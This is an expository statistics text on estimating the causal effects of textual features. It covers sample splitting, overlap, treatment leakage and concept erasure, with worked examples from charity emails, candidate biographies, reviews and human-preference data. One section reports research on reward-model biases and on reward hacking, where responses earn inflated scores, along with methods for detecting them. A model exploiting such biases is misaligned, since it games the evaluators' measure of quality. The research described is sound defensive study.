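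Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for discovering features and for testing them. If an effect is three times as large as its standard error in the full dataset, a test at the 5% level would detect it 85% of the time. With half the data, the standard error is 41% larger and the detection rate falls to 56%. If the feature must pass that test in both halves, the rate falls to 32%. An analyst can reduce this loss by using a less strict significance threshold in the training set, since most of the extra false findings will fail in the test set.

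The rule against revising g can also force researchers to run another experiment. In the second of three experiments on attitudes to immigration, Egami and colleagues applied their categories to the test set and found that some of the labels were inaccurate. Changing the labels then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a third experiment with 1,000 respondents.

Statisticians often recover the data lost to sample splitting by cross-fitting, in which the two halves swap roles and the researcher averages the results. Egami and colleagues advise against cross-fitting for discovery because researchers who have studied one half will remember what they found when they turn to the other. The two searches may also return different features, and averaging the effects of different features makes no sense.

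Splitting a large dataset loses little precision. Egami and colleagues also studied 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to find out which features of a complaint lead to a timely response from the company. They used 10% of the complaints to discover features with the supervised Indian buffet process and kept 90% for estimation, which makes standard errors only about 5% larger than the full dataset would. They found eight features. Detailed complaints and complaints about loan payments were more likely to get a prompt response, while complaints about debt collection and about threats to a person's credit report were less likely.

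The text may not cause these patterns, even if they are real. Nobody assigned the complaints at random, and splitting the data does not remove confounding. Egami and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that many of the effects are too large for confounders such as demographic differences to explain alone. They attribute the debt-collection result to collection companies caring less about their reputation with debtors. If so, the feature identifies a kind of company, and a consumer could not get a faster reply by rewording the complaint.

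### The maximally influential feature

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, make the choice of feature part of the estimand. In their example, an instructor wants to attract more students by rewriting a course's catalogue description. Let A be the description, X the fixed facts about the course, such as its subject and level, and Y its enrolment. A candidate feature is a function f(A, X) that gives each description a score between ε and 1 − ε, where 0 < ε < 1/2. For formality, the score could be the share of people who would call the description formal.

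The effect of f compares two weighted averages of enrolment. One gives more weight to descriptions with high scores, and the other to descriptions with low scores. When there is nothing else to hold fixed,

effect of f = E[f·Y]/E[f] − E[(1 − f)·Y]/E[1 − f]

Suppose half of the descriptions are lively and average 60 students, and the other half are dry and average 40. Let f be 0.9 for the lively ones and 0.1 for the dry ones. The first average is then 58 and the second is 42, so the effect is 16. This is smaller than the raw difference of 20 because each average includes descriptions of both kinds. The limits on f keep both denominators from getting close to zero.

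The full definition compares only courses with the same X and the same remainder, R, which is everything about the text except the feature. Wibisono and Wang also want to compare narrow features with broad ones, and a feature that picks out a few unusual texts can have a very large effect. They therefore multiply the effect by p(1 − p), where p is the average score among comparable texts, which gives 0.25 × 16 = 4 in the example. The maximally influential feature is the f that maximises this quantity. When one R, such as the content of the description, can serve for every candidate feature, the quantity simplifies to

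E[f(A, X)·(Y − m(R, X))]

where m(R, X) is the expected enrolment given the content and the context. In the example m is 50, and 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 is again 4. To estimate the feature, the researcher first predicts enrolment from content and context, then trains a neural network to give high scores to descriptions that did better than predicted.

The simplification depends on the strong assumption that, among descriptions with the same content and context, the formal and informal ones do not differ in length, directness or any other quality that R leaves out. Wibisono and Wang say that if they do differ, the result describes several changes together instead of a single one, which brings back the document effect.

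The search also needs limits on which functions it may consider. Wibisono and Wang prove that, with no limits beyond those on the score, the best f is 1 − ε for every description whose expected enrolment is above m and ε for every description below it. Such a feature just marks the descriptions that do better than expected, for whatever mixture of reasons. It is useful only if the high-scoring texts share something that people can recognise and change.

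In the main test on text, Wibisono and Wang took comments from Yahoo Answers and generated artificial outcomes that depended on formality. On held-out comments, the learned feature scored 1.4 on the weighted measure, compared with 2.0 for a perfect division by formality. The best division by topic scored 0.24, because people write both formally and informally on every topic. When Wibisono and Wang made formality helpful in advice threads and harmful in casual ones, the method recovered the direction of the effect in each.

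These tests show that the method can recover one strong feature that the researchers built into the outcomes. Real readers may respond weakly to many correlated features, which would be harder to recover. The method also needs a representation that separates style from content. An attempt to learn one from 20,000 news headlines failed because the learned "style" was mostly grammatical structure. Even when the search works, the held-out confidence interval applies only to the effect of the feature it found, so another feature could have a larger effect.

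### Features found in preference data

In preference data, g measures how the two responses in a pair differ. An analyst who finds features by looking at the raters' choices faces both dangers described above. One rater's habits can appear in hundreds of pairs, so for a claim about raters in general, all of each rater's choices should be on the same side of the split.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, avoid most of the problem by leaving the choices out of the discovery step. They convert each response into a list of numbers with a language model, take the difference between the two lists in a pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features, here about 4 out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes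 the responses. Another model applies that description to 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the autoencoder's measurements. Only then do they bring in the choices, with the regression

P(rater chooses A) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The features can't depend on other raters' choices, except slightly through the selection of settings such as the number 32. So a separate sample for the regression, which the paper's main text doesn't mention, matters less here than it did for the candidate biographies.

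Across seven datasets, predicting preferences from the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the preferences they revealed are alarming. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and users had often chosen toxic content over a refusal. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but raters in two other datasets disliked them.

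Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that these features cause the choices. Their regression includes one feature at a time and controls only for length, so each estimate is a document effect adjusted for length. One of their findings shows how a causal reading could be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters may have been rejecting a digression, but a reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it.

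The team tested the data's effect experimentally by reversing the raters' choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. This is causal evidence that the original choices made the reward model less safe, whatever the raters' reasons.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use raters' choices from the start. They show a language model one pair of outputs at a time, tell it which one the rater chose, and ask for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They merge similar principles, have a language model apply each one to the dataset, and keep those that reproduce the most choices. They call the resulting list a "constitution" and test it by asking a language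 model to predict choices from it.

A data split matters more here because the human choices shape the principles, but Findeis and colleagues used one in only some of their experiments. In one of these, they drew up constitutions from 65 pairs in the AlpacaEval dataset and tested them on 65 others. They also reversed all the human choices so that a model couldn't succeed by relying on its own sense of a good answer. The model agreed with 66% of the reversed choices when given a constitution and 27% without one, which shows that the principles carried information about new pairs.

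Findeis and colleagues had only 9 and 12 choices from two individual users of Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and did not split them into training and test sets. Each user's constitution improved predictions of that user's choices but didn't transfer well to the other user. They conclude that the constitutions captured individual differences, but overfitting would produce the same pattern. A principle that picks answers at random has a 2% chance of matching at least 8 of 9 choices, so among 100 such principles about two would appear to describe the user well. The same concern applies to their comparison of two demographic groups, which used 30 and 80 pairs. They consider the lack of a split acceptable for explaining a given set of data, but it leaves open whether the principles describe anything beyond those pairs.

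Their search for biases rests on much more data. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and evaluated them on about 13,000 pairs, over nine tenths of which played no part in the discovery. The figures show how often raters chose the response that each principle favours:

| Select the response that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
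| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

With samples this large, the preference for length is unlikely to be a chance result, but it may be mislabelled. The language model marked the principle about "overly lengthy" responses as relevant to 97% of the pairs. Nearly every pair is unlikely to have contained an overly long answer, so the model was probably just identifying the longer one. A larger sample can't correct this failure of fidelity, which matters because a mild preference for longer answers is much less worrying than a preference for excessive length.

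Findeis and colleagues state that their results do not show causality, and that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. Like those of Movva and colleagues, the results are predictive. A developer can use them to see what a reward model might learn from the data, since a model can learn any feature that predicts the choices. They do not show whether raters would still favour numbered lists if the content stayed the same.

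### Features found in reward models

Causal claims are easier to test when the outcome is a reward model's score instead of a person's choice. A researcher can score an answer, alter it, and score it again without the first scoring affecting the second. The researcher therefore observes both potential outcomes, and the remaining difficulty is altering only the feature in question.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that uses this. The researchers took 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, generated possible explanations for each pair of scores, and filtered them with counterfactual tests, which left six candidate biases. They then rewrote rejected answers to add one of these biases without improving the substance, and trained reward models to keep rejecting them. This improved results for several kinds of reward hacking, in which an answer earns a high score without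 deserving it. The gains were especially clear for two models, only one of which had supplied the original scores. Fifty pairs are too few to show how common each bias is or which others exist, but the improvement in a second model suggests that the six are not just peculiarities of the sample.

*IR³* (2026) starts from answers already known to have inflated scores and looks for features that contribute more to the reward on those answers than on answers in general. It checks the selected features with permutation tests, which estimate how often chance would produce a contribution that large, and corrects for the number of features tested. These steps guard against the kind of false finding in the coin-tossing example, but they don't show that a selected feature is undeserving of reward, because a legitimate quality could also be more common among the inflated answers.

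The 2026 method *BiasReducer* uses seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, that its researchers chose in advance based on earlier studies. Fixing the list leaves little risk that a search will turn up spurious patterns, but the method can't reveal biases outside the list.

Automated searches can also miss features that matter. *UNMASK* found no significant surface feature in one section of a reward-model benchmark, but its search could not show whether the section lacked such cues or contained cues that the candidate features couldn't express. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because the numerical representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness. On such questions, their method could easily have attributed raters' choices to the style of the correct answers rather than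 to their correctness.

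## Overlap when every text is different

To estimate the effect of a feature, researchers need texts with and without it that are otherwise comparable. Overlap fails when such texts are missing, and this can happen in three ways. The exact same text almost never recurs, a long list of covariates can predict almost perfectly whether a text has the feature, and two features that both matter to readers may rarely occur apart. A method that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

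### No text has a comparison group

Wibisono and Wang point out that most exact course descriptions occur only once, and many plausible ones never occur. Enrolment records therefore can't show what would happen if every course used one particular description instead of another. Knowing this would be of little use anyway, since nobody wants every course to have the same description.

Even experiments that assemble their texts from standard parts have this problem. In the first round of Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong experiment, 1,983 people responded to texts drawn from 555,660 possibilities. If all the texts were equally likely, we would expect only three or four pairs of respondents to have read the same one. Fong and Grimmer could still estimate the effect of the commitment argument, because many people read texts with it and many read texts without it.

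Adjusting for the whole text doesn't help either. An email's exact words determine whether it is polite, so once we know them, the probability that it is polite is 0 or 1, which violates overlap. Fong and Grimmer object that an effect defined this way makes no sense, because the same text can't appear both with and without the feature. Gui and Veitch call the violation "apparent", because a condensed representation of the text might keep the confounders and still leave the politeness uncertain. Such a representation is hard to find, and *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes overlap within the representation as a uniquely fragile assumption for text.

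### Many covariates predict the treatment too well

Suppose researchers replace each text with a list of covariates, such as its topic, length and vocabulary. A longer list makes ignorability more plausible, because it is less likely to omit a confounder. It also makes the treatment easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how serious this is. They study strict overlap, which requires that for some fixed η between 0 and 0.5,

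η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η

for every X. Ordinary overlap allows propensity scores arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Strict overlap doesn't, and flexible estimators that make few assumptions about the outcome need it for their usual guarantees of precision.

An invented example shows why long lists of features cause problems. Half of a large set of biographies mention military service. The researchers also record other features, each found in 55% of the military biographies and 45% of the rest. Within each half, these features are independent of one another.

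| Features recorded | Accuracy of the best guess about military service | Biographies with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 100% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Each feature alone is only weak evidence of military service, but the evidence accumulates. With 1,000 features, almost every biography is either clearly military or clearly not, so almost no comparable cases remain.

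D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. If there are p covariates, the difference between the groups' means, averaged over the covariates, is at most

√(λB/p)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix in one of the groups, which is large when the covariates are strongly correlated. B depends only on η and the share of treated cases. When half the cases are treated, B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4, or 7.1 for η = 0.1. In the biography example, this limits the average difference to 42 percentage points with 10 features, 13 with 100 and 4 with 1,000. The actual difference is always 10 points, so strict overlap at η = 0.1 is impossible with 1,000 features. It also fails with 100 features, as the table shows, even though 10 points is within the 13-point limit.

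The intuition comes from another of their results, that under strict overlap no classifier can identify the treatment correctly more than 1 − η of the time. If accuracy can never exceed 90%, for example, the average covariate must add less and less new information about the treatment as the list of covariates grows. These results describe the whole population of texts, so a larger sample doesn't relax them.

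The biography example is harsher than most real cases because its features are independent. In real text, counts of "army", "soldier" and "enlisted" provide much of the same information. If a few underlying factors drive all the covariates, λ can grow as fast as p and the limit need not tighten. Gui and Veitch similarly note that their method assumes a low-dimensional summary is enough to handle confounding.

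Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe the choice of representation as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. They show that the bias from whatever a representation omits is at most

σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

where σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome and ν² is the average squared weight that the estimator gives to a text. The researcher sets C_Y and C_D to reflect how much the omitted information could explain about the outcome and the treatment. A richer representation usually lowers σ, but it can raise ν by pushing propensity scores towards 0 and 1.

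They tested this on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, adjusting for between two and nine categories of words. Overlap worsened as they added categories, but the estimates moved closer to the true effects. In a second test, they used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs. One language-model representation, MPNet, had much worse overlap than the others. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved overlap without much loss of fidelity, and brought the estimate inside the confidence interval from a clinical trial. This is only weak support for compression, since every estimate's 95% interval included zero. Two other representations with as many dimensions as MPNet had much better overlap even before compression, so overlap depends on more than the number of dimensions.

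### From overlap of texts to overlap of features

Researchers don't need repeated texts if they assume that a few latent features account for a text's whole effect. Under this assumption, which Egami and colleagues call sufficiency, readers respond identically on average to any two texts to which g assigns the same features. Texts with the same features can therefore substitute for one another, so overlap requires only that every combination of features occurs.

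This requirement is still hard to meet. Fong and Grimmer found ten features in candidate biographies, which gives 1,024 possible combinations, but they had only 1,246 biographies. They didn't need to observe every combination because their regression added up a separate effect for each feature, which assumes that a feature has the same effect whatever other features are present.

Sufficiency can also be false. Egami and colleagues imagine two biographies that both say the candidate served in the military, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. If g records only military service, it treats these as equivalent, though voters surely wouldn't. Adding dishonourable discharge to g fixes this but violates overlap, because nobody can be discharged without having served. Fong and Grimmer suggest that researchers either measure and adjust for a feature that occurs only alongside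 the treatment, or count it as part of the treatment. With the second option, the effect of military service is an average over veterans with honourable and dishonourable records.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt these assumptions to preference learning. They separate the features of the prompt, s, from the features of each response given that prompt, z and z′. Correctness belongs to the second group, since we can't judge it without knowing the question. Their latent sufficiency assumption is that the reward depends on the texts only through these features. Latent positivity is the assumption that every combination of s, z and z′ has a chance of occurring. Let L be 1 if the rater chooses y and 0 if the rater chooses y′. With consistency and ignorability as well, they prove that

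E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | s, z, z′]

The left side is the share of raters who would choose y over y′ if everyone faced that pair. The right side is the share who chose the first response in observed pairs with the same features. Researchers can therefore predict choices between responses that no rater has seen.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the prompt's features rarely add the same amount to both rewards, so the features rarely cancel out. For instance, raters may want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the value of conciseness depends on the task.

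Latent positivity is extremely demanding if taken literally. If each response has ten yes-or-no features, a pair has over a million possible combinations for every type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. A Bradley-Terry model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward has only ten weights to estimate. It uses those weights to predict the missing combinations, so its predictions depend on whether the features' effects really do add up this way.

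### When two features rarely occur apart

Even with just two features, both measured perfectly, the data may contain too few of the informative cases. Take 1,000 texts that are long or short and correct or wrong, and give the outcome random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The effect of length is the difference between long and short texts, averaged over correct and wrong ones:

| | Balanced data | Correlated data |
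|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 250 | 495 |
| Long and wrong | 250 | 5 |
| Short and correct | 250 | 5 |
| Short and wrong | 250 | 495 |
| Standard error of the length effect | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The variance of this estimate is one quarter of the sum of 1/n over the four cells. It is ¼ × 4/250 = 0.004 for the balanced data and ¼ × (2/5 + 2/495) = 0.101 for the correlated data, which gives standard errors of 0.06 and 0.32. If the true effect is 0.3, a test at the 5% level would detect it more than 99% of the time in the balanced data but only 16% of the time in the correlated data. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the correlated data comes from the ten unusual texts, so the standard error would still be 0.32 even with an unlimited supply of the two common kinds.

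In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) prove that overlap follows from an assumption they call separability, which rules out, for example, a treatment that the other features completely determine. The correlated data have overlap in this sense because all four combinations occur, but the estimate is too imprecise to be much use. Imai and Nakamura recommend plotting the estimated propensity scores, which would reveal the problem here because the probability of being long is 0.99 for correct texts and 0.01 for wrong ones. They also suggest a score that measures whether the possible values of one variable depend on the other, but it would not detect this problem because it depends only on which combinations occur, not on how often they occur.

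The measure ν² from Lin and colleagues is 4 for the balanced data and 101 for the correlated data. ν is therefore about five times as large for the correlated data, and so is the width of their bound on the bias from omitted features, other things being equal.

In preference data, the features have to vary separately within pairs. Suppose a developer takes the balanced texts and pairs each long correct answer with a short wrong one. The developer then pairs the short correct answers with one another, and the long wrong answers with one another. All four kinds of answer are still equally common, but whenever the two answers in a pair differ in length or correctness, the longer one is also the correct one. The developer therefore can't tell from the raters' choices whether they prefer longer answers or correct ones.

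### Why a held-out test set hides the problem

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following shows how this shortage can go unnoticed. They built four training sets of 15,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They controlled the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. The reward model received numerical representations of the texts from the language model Llama 3 8B, but not the scores for either quality.

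Raising the training correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy by less than two points on new pairs with the same correlation, but by almost seven on the negatively correlated test set. That set had a correlation of −0.8 because it contained only conflicts, pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Even at a training correlation of 0.6, close to the full dataset's 0.63, accuracy on conflicts was almost five points lower than at 0.

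Conflicts matter because they show which quality counts for more. When one response is better in both respects, any model that values both qualities will choose it, whatever their relative weights. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicts is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 50% at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9.

A held-out test set from the same source has the same shortage of conflicts as the training set. At a correlation of 0.9, conflicts make up about 14% of the pairs, so recovering those seven points on conflicts would raise overall accuracy by only about one point. A developer could easily overlook a difference that small. Reporting accuracy on conflicts separately would reveal the weakness, but the developer would have to know which features to check.

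Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the loss to the small number of conflicts, which makes the estimated weights unstable. They describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve, because every combination still occurs. The small number of conflicts is probably not the whole explanation. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the training set would contain about 2,000 conflicts, which should be plenty to estimate two weights if the model were given the two scores. But the model also had to learn to recognise truthfulness and instruction-following from the texts, and the two are hard to tell apart when they usually occur together.

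### What the remedies give up

Trimming drops the texts whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of texts with scores between η and 1 − η can't exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by η. When the covariates predict the treatment well, trimming therefore discards most of the sample. In the biography example with 1,000 features, a threshold of 0.1 keeps one text in 500. In the correlated length data, even a threshold of 0.05 removes every text. If any texts remain, the estimate applies only to them, unless the effect is the same for all texts.

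Imai and Nakamura also mention overlap weights, which weight each text in proportion to e(1 − e). These weights avoid a sharp cut-off and count texts with e near 0.5 the most. They don't help with the correlated length data, because e(1 − e) is the same for correct and wrong texts.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest that researchers could modify the covariates instead of the sample, by removing information that predicts the treatment but isn't needed to control confounding. This keeps all the texts, but a researcher who removes a confounder will bias the estimate.

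Researchers can also change the estimand to the effect among texts that have the feature. This requires only that each kind of text with the feature has counterparts without it. Suppose there are 250 long correct answers, 250 short correct ones, 500 short wrong ones and no long wrong ones. Researchers can't estimate how length affects wrong answers from these data, but they can estimate its effect among long answers with a standard error of 0.09. In the correlated data, however, changing the estimand raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.45, because nearly all the long answers are correct and there are only five short correct ones to compare them with.

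Egami and colleagues let the researcher choose the estimand explicitly. Their average marginal component effect averages the effect of one feature over combinations of the others. The researcher sets the weights and can give zero weight to combinations that hardly occur. Wibisono and Wang's bounded feature scores similarly keep enough texts on both sides of the comparison. Both approaches leave out the missing combinations, so they don't help a developer who needs to know how a reward model will score one of them, such as long wrong answers.

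Stronger assumptions can compensate for missing overlap. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a feature has the same effect on every text, overlap is necessary only for some of the texts. In Fong and Grimmer's advertising example, however, a researcher who had comparable ads only among the non-policy ones and assumed that negativity has the same effect in every ad would underestimate its effect in policy ads by more than half.

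Collecting more data of the same kind is inefficient. To match the precision of the balanced data, the researcher with the correlated data would need about 24,000 more texts in the original proportions, but only 324 more if each were either long and wrong or short and correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in robotics tasks. Standard methods improved only slightly as the number of preference queries rose from 200 to 2,000. The paper's explanation is that the extra samples reinforced the models' reliance on spurious features. Its own method, which also learns from stated reasons for the choices, made better use of the additional data.

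Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately collecting the missing comparisons, for example by generating two responses that differ in a single latent feature. To do this, developers have to know which features to vary and be able to vary them separately. The added texts also change the mix. The 324 additions would raise the share of unusual combinations in the length data from 1% to 25%, so anyone who wanted the original document effect would have to reweight the texts. Some combinations are also hard to produce. Complete answers often need elaboration, so a developer may find very few that are also brief, even among many generated responses.

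## Representations that give away the treatment

The way an analyst represents text can remove the overlap between courteous and blunt emails, even when they overlap well in reality. Suppose the charity's emails to past donors mention the recipient's last gift, while those to new contacts don't. An analyst who lacks the charity's records could then adjust for the text instead of donor history. But a representation detailed enough to capture the mention of a gift will probably also capture whether the email is courteous. Emails with the same representation would then be all courteous or all blunt, so the analyst couldn't compare the two kinds.

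This problem, called treatment leakage, occurs when the representation that the analyst adjusts for contains the words or signals that define the treatment. A cruder representation might leave out the courtesy, but it might also leave out the gift, which would bring back the confounding.

### How much prediction is too much

In the charity's data, donor history predicts the tone correctly 80% of the time, because the staff sent the courteous version to 80% of past donors and the blunt one to 80% of new contacts. The best possible classifier would therefore have a 20% error rate when guessing the tone from a representation that contained only donor history. A much lower error rate is a sign of leakage, while a much higher one means that the representation has lost some of the donor history.

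In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky state for representations the same limit that D'Amour and colleagues proved for covariates. If R is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the representation, then for any a between 0 and 0.5,

share of texts with a propensity score between a and 1 − a ≤ R/a

This is because even the best classifier is wrong about a text in that range with probability at least a, so if many texts lie in the range, the overall error rate can't be low. If R is 2% and a is 0.1, at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of the texts have moderate scores, and the other 80% or more have almost no counterparts.

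Nobody can compute R exactly, but a real classifier's error rate on new texts can't be lower than R, apart from sampling error. A low error rate is therefore good evidence of poor overlap, but a high one may only mean that the classifier is weak. In real data, the analyst also doesn't know what error rate the confounders alone would give, the equivalent of the 20% above.

### Predicting outcomes from the whole text

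Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, proposed an estimator called TextCause that uses no propensity scores. A small language model, DistilBERT, turns each text into a list of numbers. Two prediction layers, or heads, then predict the outcome from those numbers. One head learns only from texts that have the feature and the other only from texts that lack it. The model also practises filling in hidden words during training, so that it keeps its general knowledge of language. Once trained, both heads make a prediction for every text, and the estimate is

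the average of Q(1, X) − Q(0, X)

where X is the text and Q(t, X) is the predicted outcome with the treatment set to t.

Pryzant and colleagues still have to assume overlap, and leaving out the propensity score makes a lack of it harder to notice. The head for blunt emails is trained only on blunt emails, so its prediction for a courteous email is an extrapolation that can't be checked against any data. If the shared representation contains courtesy, the model can even capture the whole effect of courtesy through that representation and give both heads the same weights. It then predicts every observed outcome well, but switching heads doesn't change the prediction, so the estimated effect is zero whatever the true effect is.

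Gui and Veitch keep the two heads but adjust for much less. Their treatment-ignorant (TI) estimator reduces each text to a pair of numbers:

η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

In the charity example, emails that mention a past gift have the pair (30%, 35%), and all others have (10%, 15%). Tone does not affect the pair, so the pair reveals donor history without revealing the tone. Among emails with the pair (30%, 35%), 80% are courteous and 20% are blunt, which is the overlap that the analyst needs.

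The analyst first trains a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the feature. The model also has a third head that predicts the treatment. The analyst discards this head's output, but training it makes the model less likely to drop confounders. The analyst then estimates each text's propensity score from its two predicted outcomes alone, and finally combines the predictions and scores in a version of the augmented estimator that averages over texts with the feature. For the confidence intervals to be valid in large samples, the outcome model's error only has to slightly more than halve with each sixteenfold increase in data. An estimator that uses only the outcome model needs the error to more than halve with each fourfold increase.

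Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star ones. They simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true effect, and made them depend on whether the product was a CD. These are the results from one setting with a true effect of 1, strong confounding and little noise:

| Estimator | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
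|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference | 2.143 | not reported |
| Outcome model only | 0.376 | 0% |
| TI, as recommended | 0.059 | 84% |
| TI, logistic regression for propensity scores | 0.057 | 84% |
| TI, nearest neighbours for propensity scores | 0.334 | 0% |
| TI, AdaBoost for propensity scores | 0.349 | 0% |

The TI estimator had less bias than the outcome model in seven of the eight settings. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, which is still too low but far better than the outcome model's 0% to 2%. Gui and Veitch attribute the low coverage to inaccurate outcome predictions, and coverage approached 95% in the datasets where those predictions were most accurate.

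The last two rows are more worrying. If the pair contained no trace of the treatment beyond the confounding, a flexible method for estimating propensity scores shouldn't do so much worse than logistic regression. One explanation is that the estimated pairs leak the treatment. Half of each pair is an extrapolation, and a real network may extrapolate differently for five-star and one-star reviews. A flexible classifier could detect that difference even though a simple one would miss it.

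### Hiding the words that define the treatment

*The Confounder Trap* deals with leakage before any model sees the text. Suppose that words such as "loved" and "hated" determine whether a review counts as positive. The analyst deletes them and learns a representation from the words that remain. Those words may still predict the treatment, because people may write more positive reviews of books than of films, but that is the confounding that the analyst wants to adjust for. The researchers prove that overlap survives if the remaining text tells us nothing more about the treatment once we know the confounders:

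T ⊥ remaining text, given Z

They tested this first with topic models. They generated artificial documents from 20 topics, two of which defined the treatment, and set the true effect to 0.5. Across 1,000 simulations, the unadjusted difference was too high by 0.110 on average. The biases of the adjusted estimates were:

| Representation | Outcome regression | Weighting | Augmented | Propensity scores outside 0.1–0.9 |
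|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 topics | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| 18 topics, after deleting treatment words | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| All 20 topics, after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |

With all 20 topics, almost no document had a counterpart, yet outcome regression was only slightly biased. The regression extrapolated correctly because the simulated outcomes were a weighted sum of the topics. Real readers' responses may not have that form, so the regression could be more biased on real data.

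LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change to the representations that gives every class of a concept the same average representation. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about the concept if and only if those averages are equal. LEACE gave the best overlap in the table, but all three of its estimates had the same bias as no adjustment.

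The charity example shows why. Represent each email by two numbers, one for courtesy and one that is 1 if the email mentions a past gift and 0 if not. The second number averages 0.8 among courteous emails and 0.2 among blunt ones. LEACE makes the first number constant and subtracts these group averages from the second:

| Email | Mentions a gift | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous, past donor | 1 | 0.2 |
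| Courteous, new contact | 0 | −0.8 |
| Blunt, past donor | 1 | 0.8 |
| Blunt, new contact | 0 | −0.2 |

Both groups now average zero, so a linear outcome regression has no difference between them to adjust for and returns the raw gap of 17 points instead of the true 5. Logistic regression gives every email the same propensity score, so weighting doesn't help either. The courteous emails went mostly to past donors, and LEACE erased that correlation along with the courtesy.

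The erasure also doesn't hide the tone from a more flexible method. Each of the four values in the last column belongs to only one kind of email, so a decision tree could recover the tone perfectly and overlap would fail again. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. In this example, a randomly chosen courteous email has a higher value than a randomly chosen blunt one 64% of the time.

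*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, a related method that erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the representation and a label of interest. A linear outcome regression would still return the unadjusted difference, even if the outcome were used as that label to try to preserve the confounders, because SPLINCE equalises the group averages.

Deleting words would destroy the word order that language models rely on. For these models, the *Confounder Trap* researchers replace each treatment word with a placeholder during training. They make the final predictions from the original text, because the placeholders could themselves reveal the treatment. They also add a penalty when estimated propensity scores fall outside 0.1 to 0.9. They compared this method with TextCause and the TI estimator on about 13,500 Amazon products, using real reviews and simulated outcomes.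 These are the average biases over 100 simulations:

| Estimator | Yes-or-no outcome, weak confounding | Yes-or-no outcome, strong confounding | Numerical outcome, weak confounding | Numerical outcome, strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.151 | 0.235 | 0.606 | 1.060 |
| TextCause | 0.153 | 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.778 |
| TI, extreme scores dropped | 0.051 | 0.049 | −0.107 | −0.161 |
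| TI, extreme scores capped | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Masking | 0.029 | 0.100 | −0.043 | −0.067 |

Masking had the lowest mean squared error in three of the four settings and nearly tied with the capped TI estimator in the fourth. Between 87% and 98% of masking's propensity scores were moderate, compared with 2% to 6% for the TI estimator. That contrast exaggerates the benefit of hiding the words, because only 16% to 27% of masking's scores were moderate without the penalty. The estimates were about as accurate without it.

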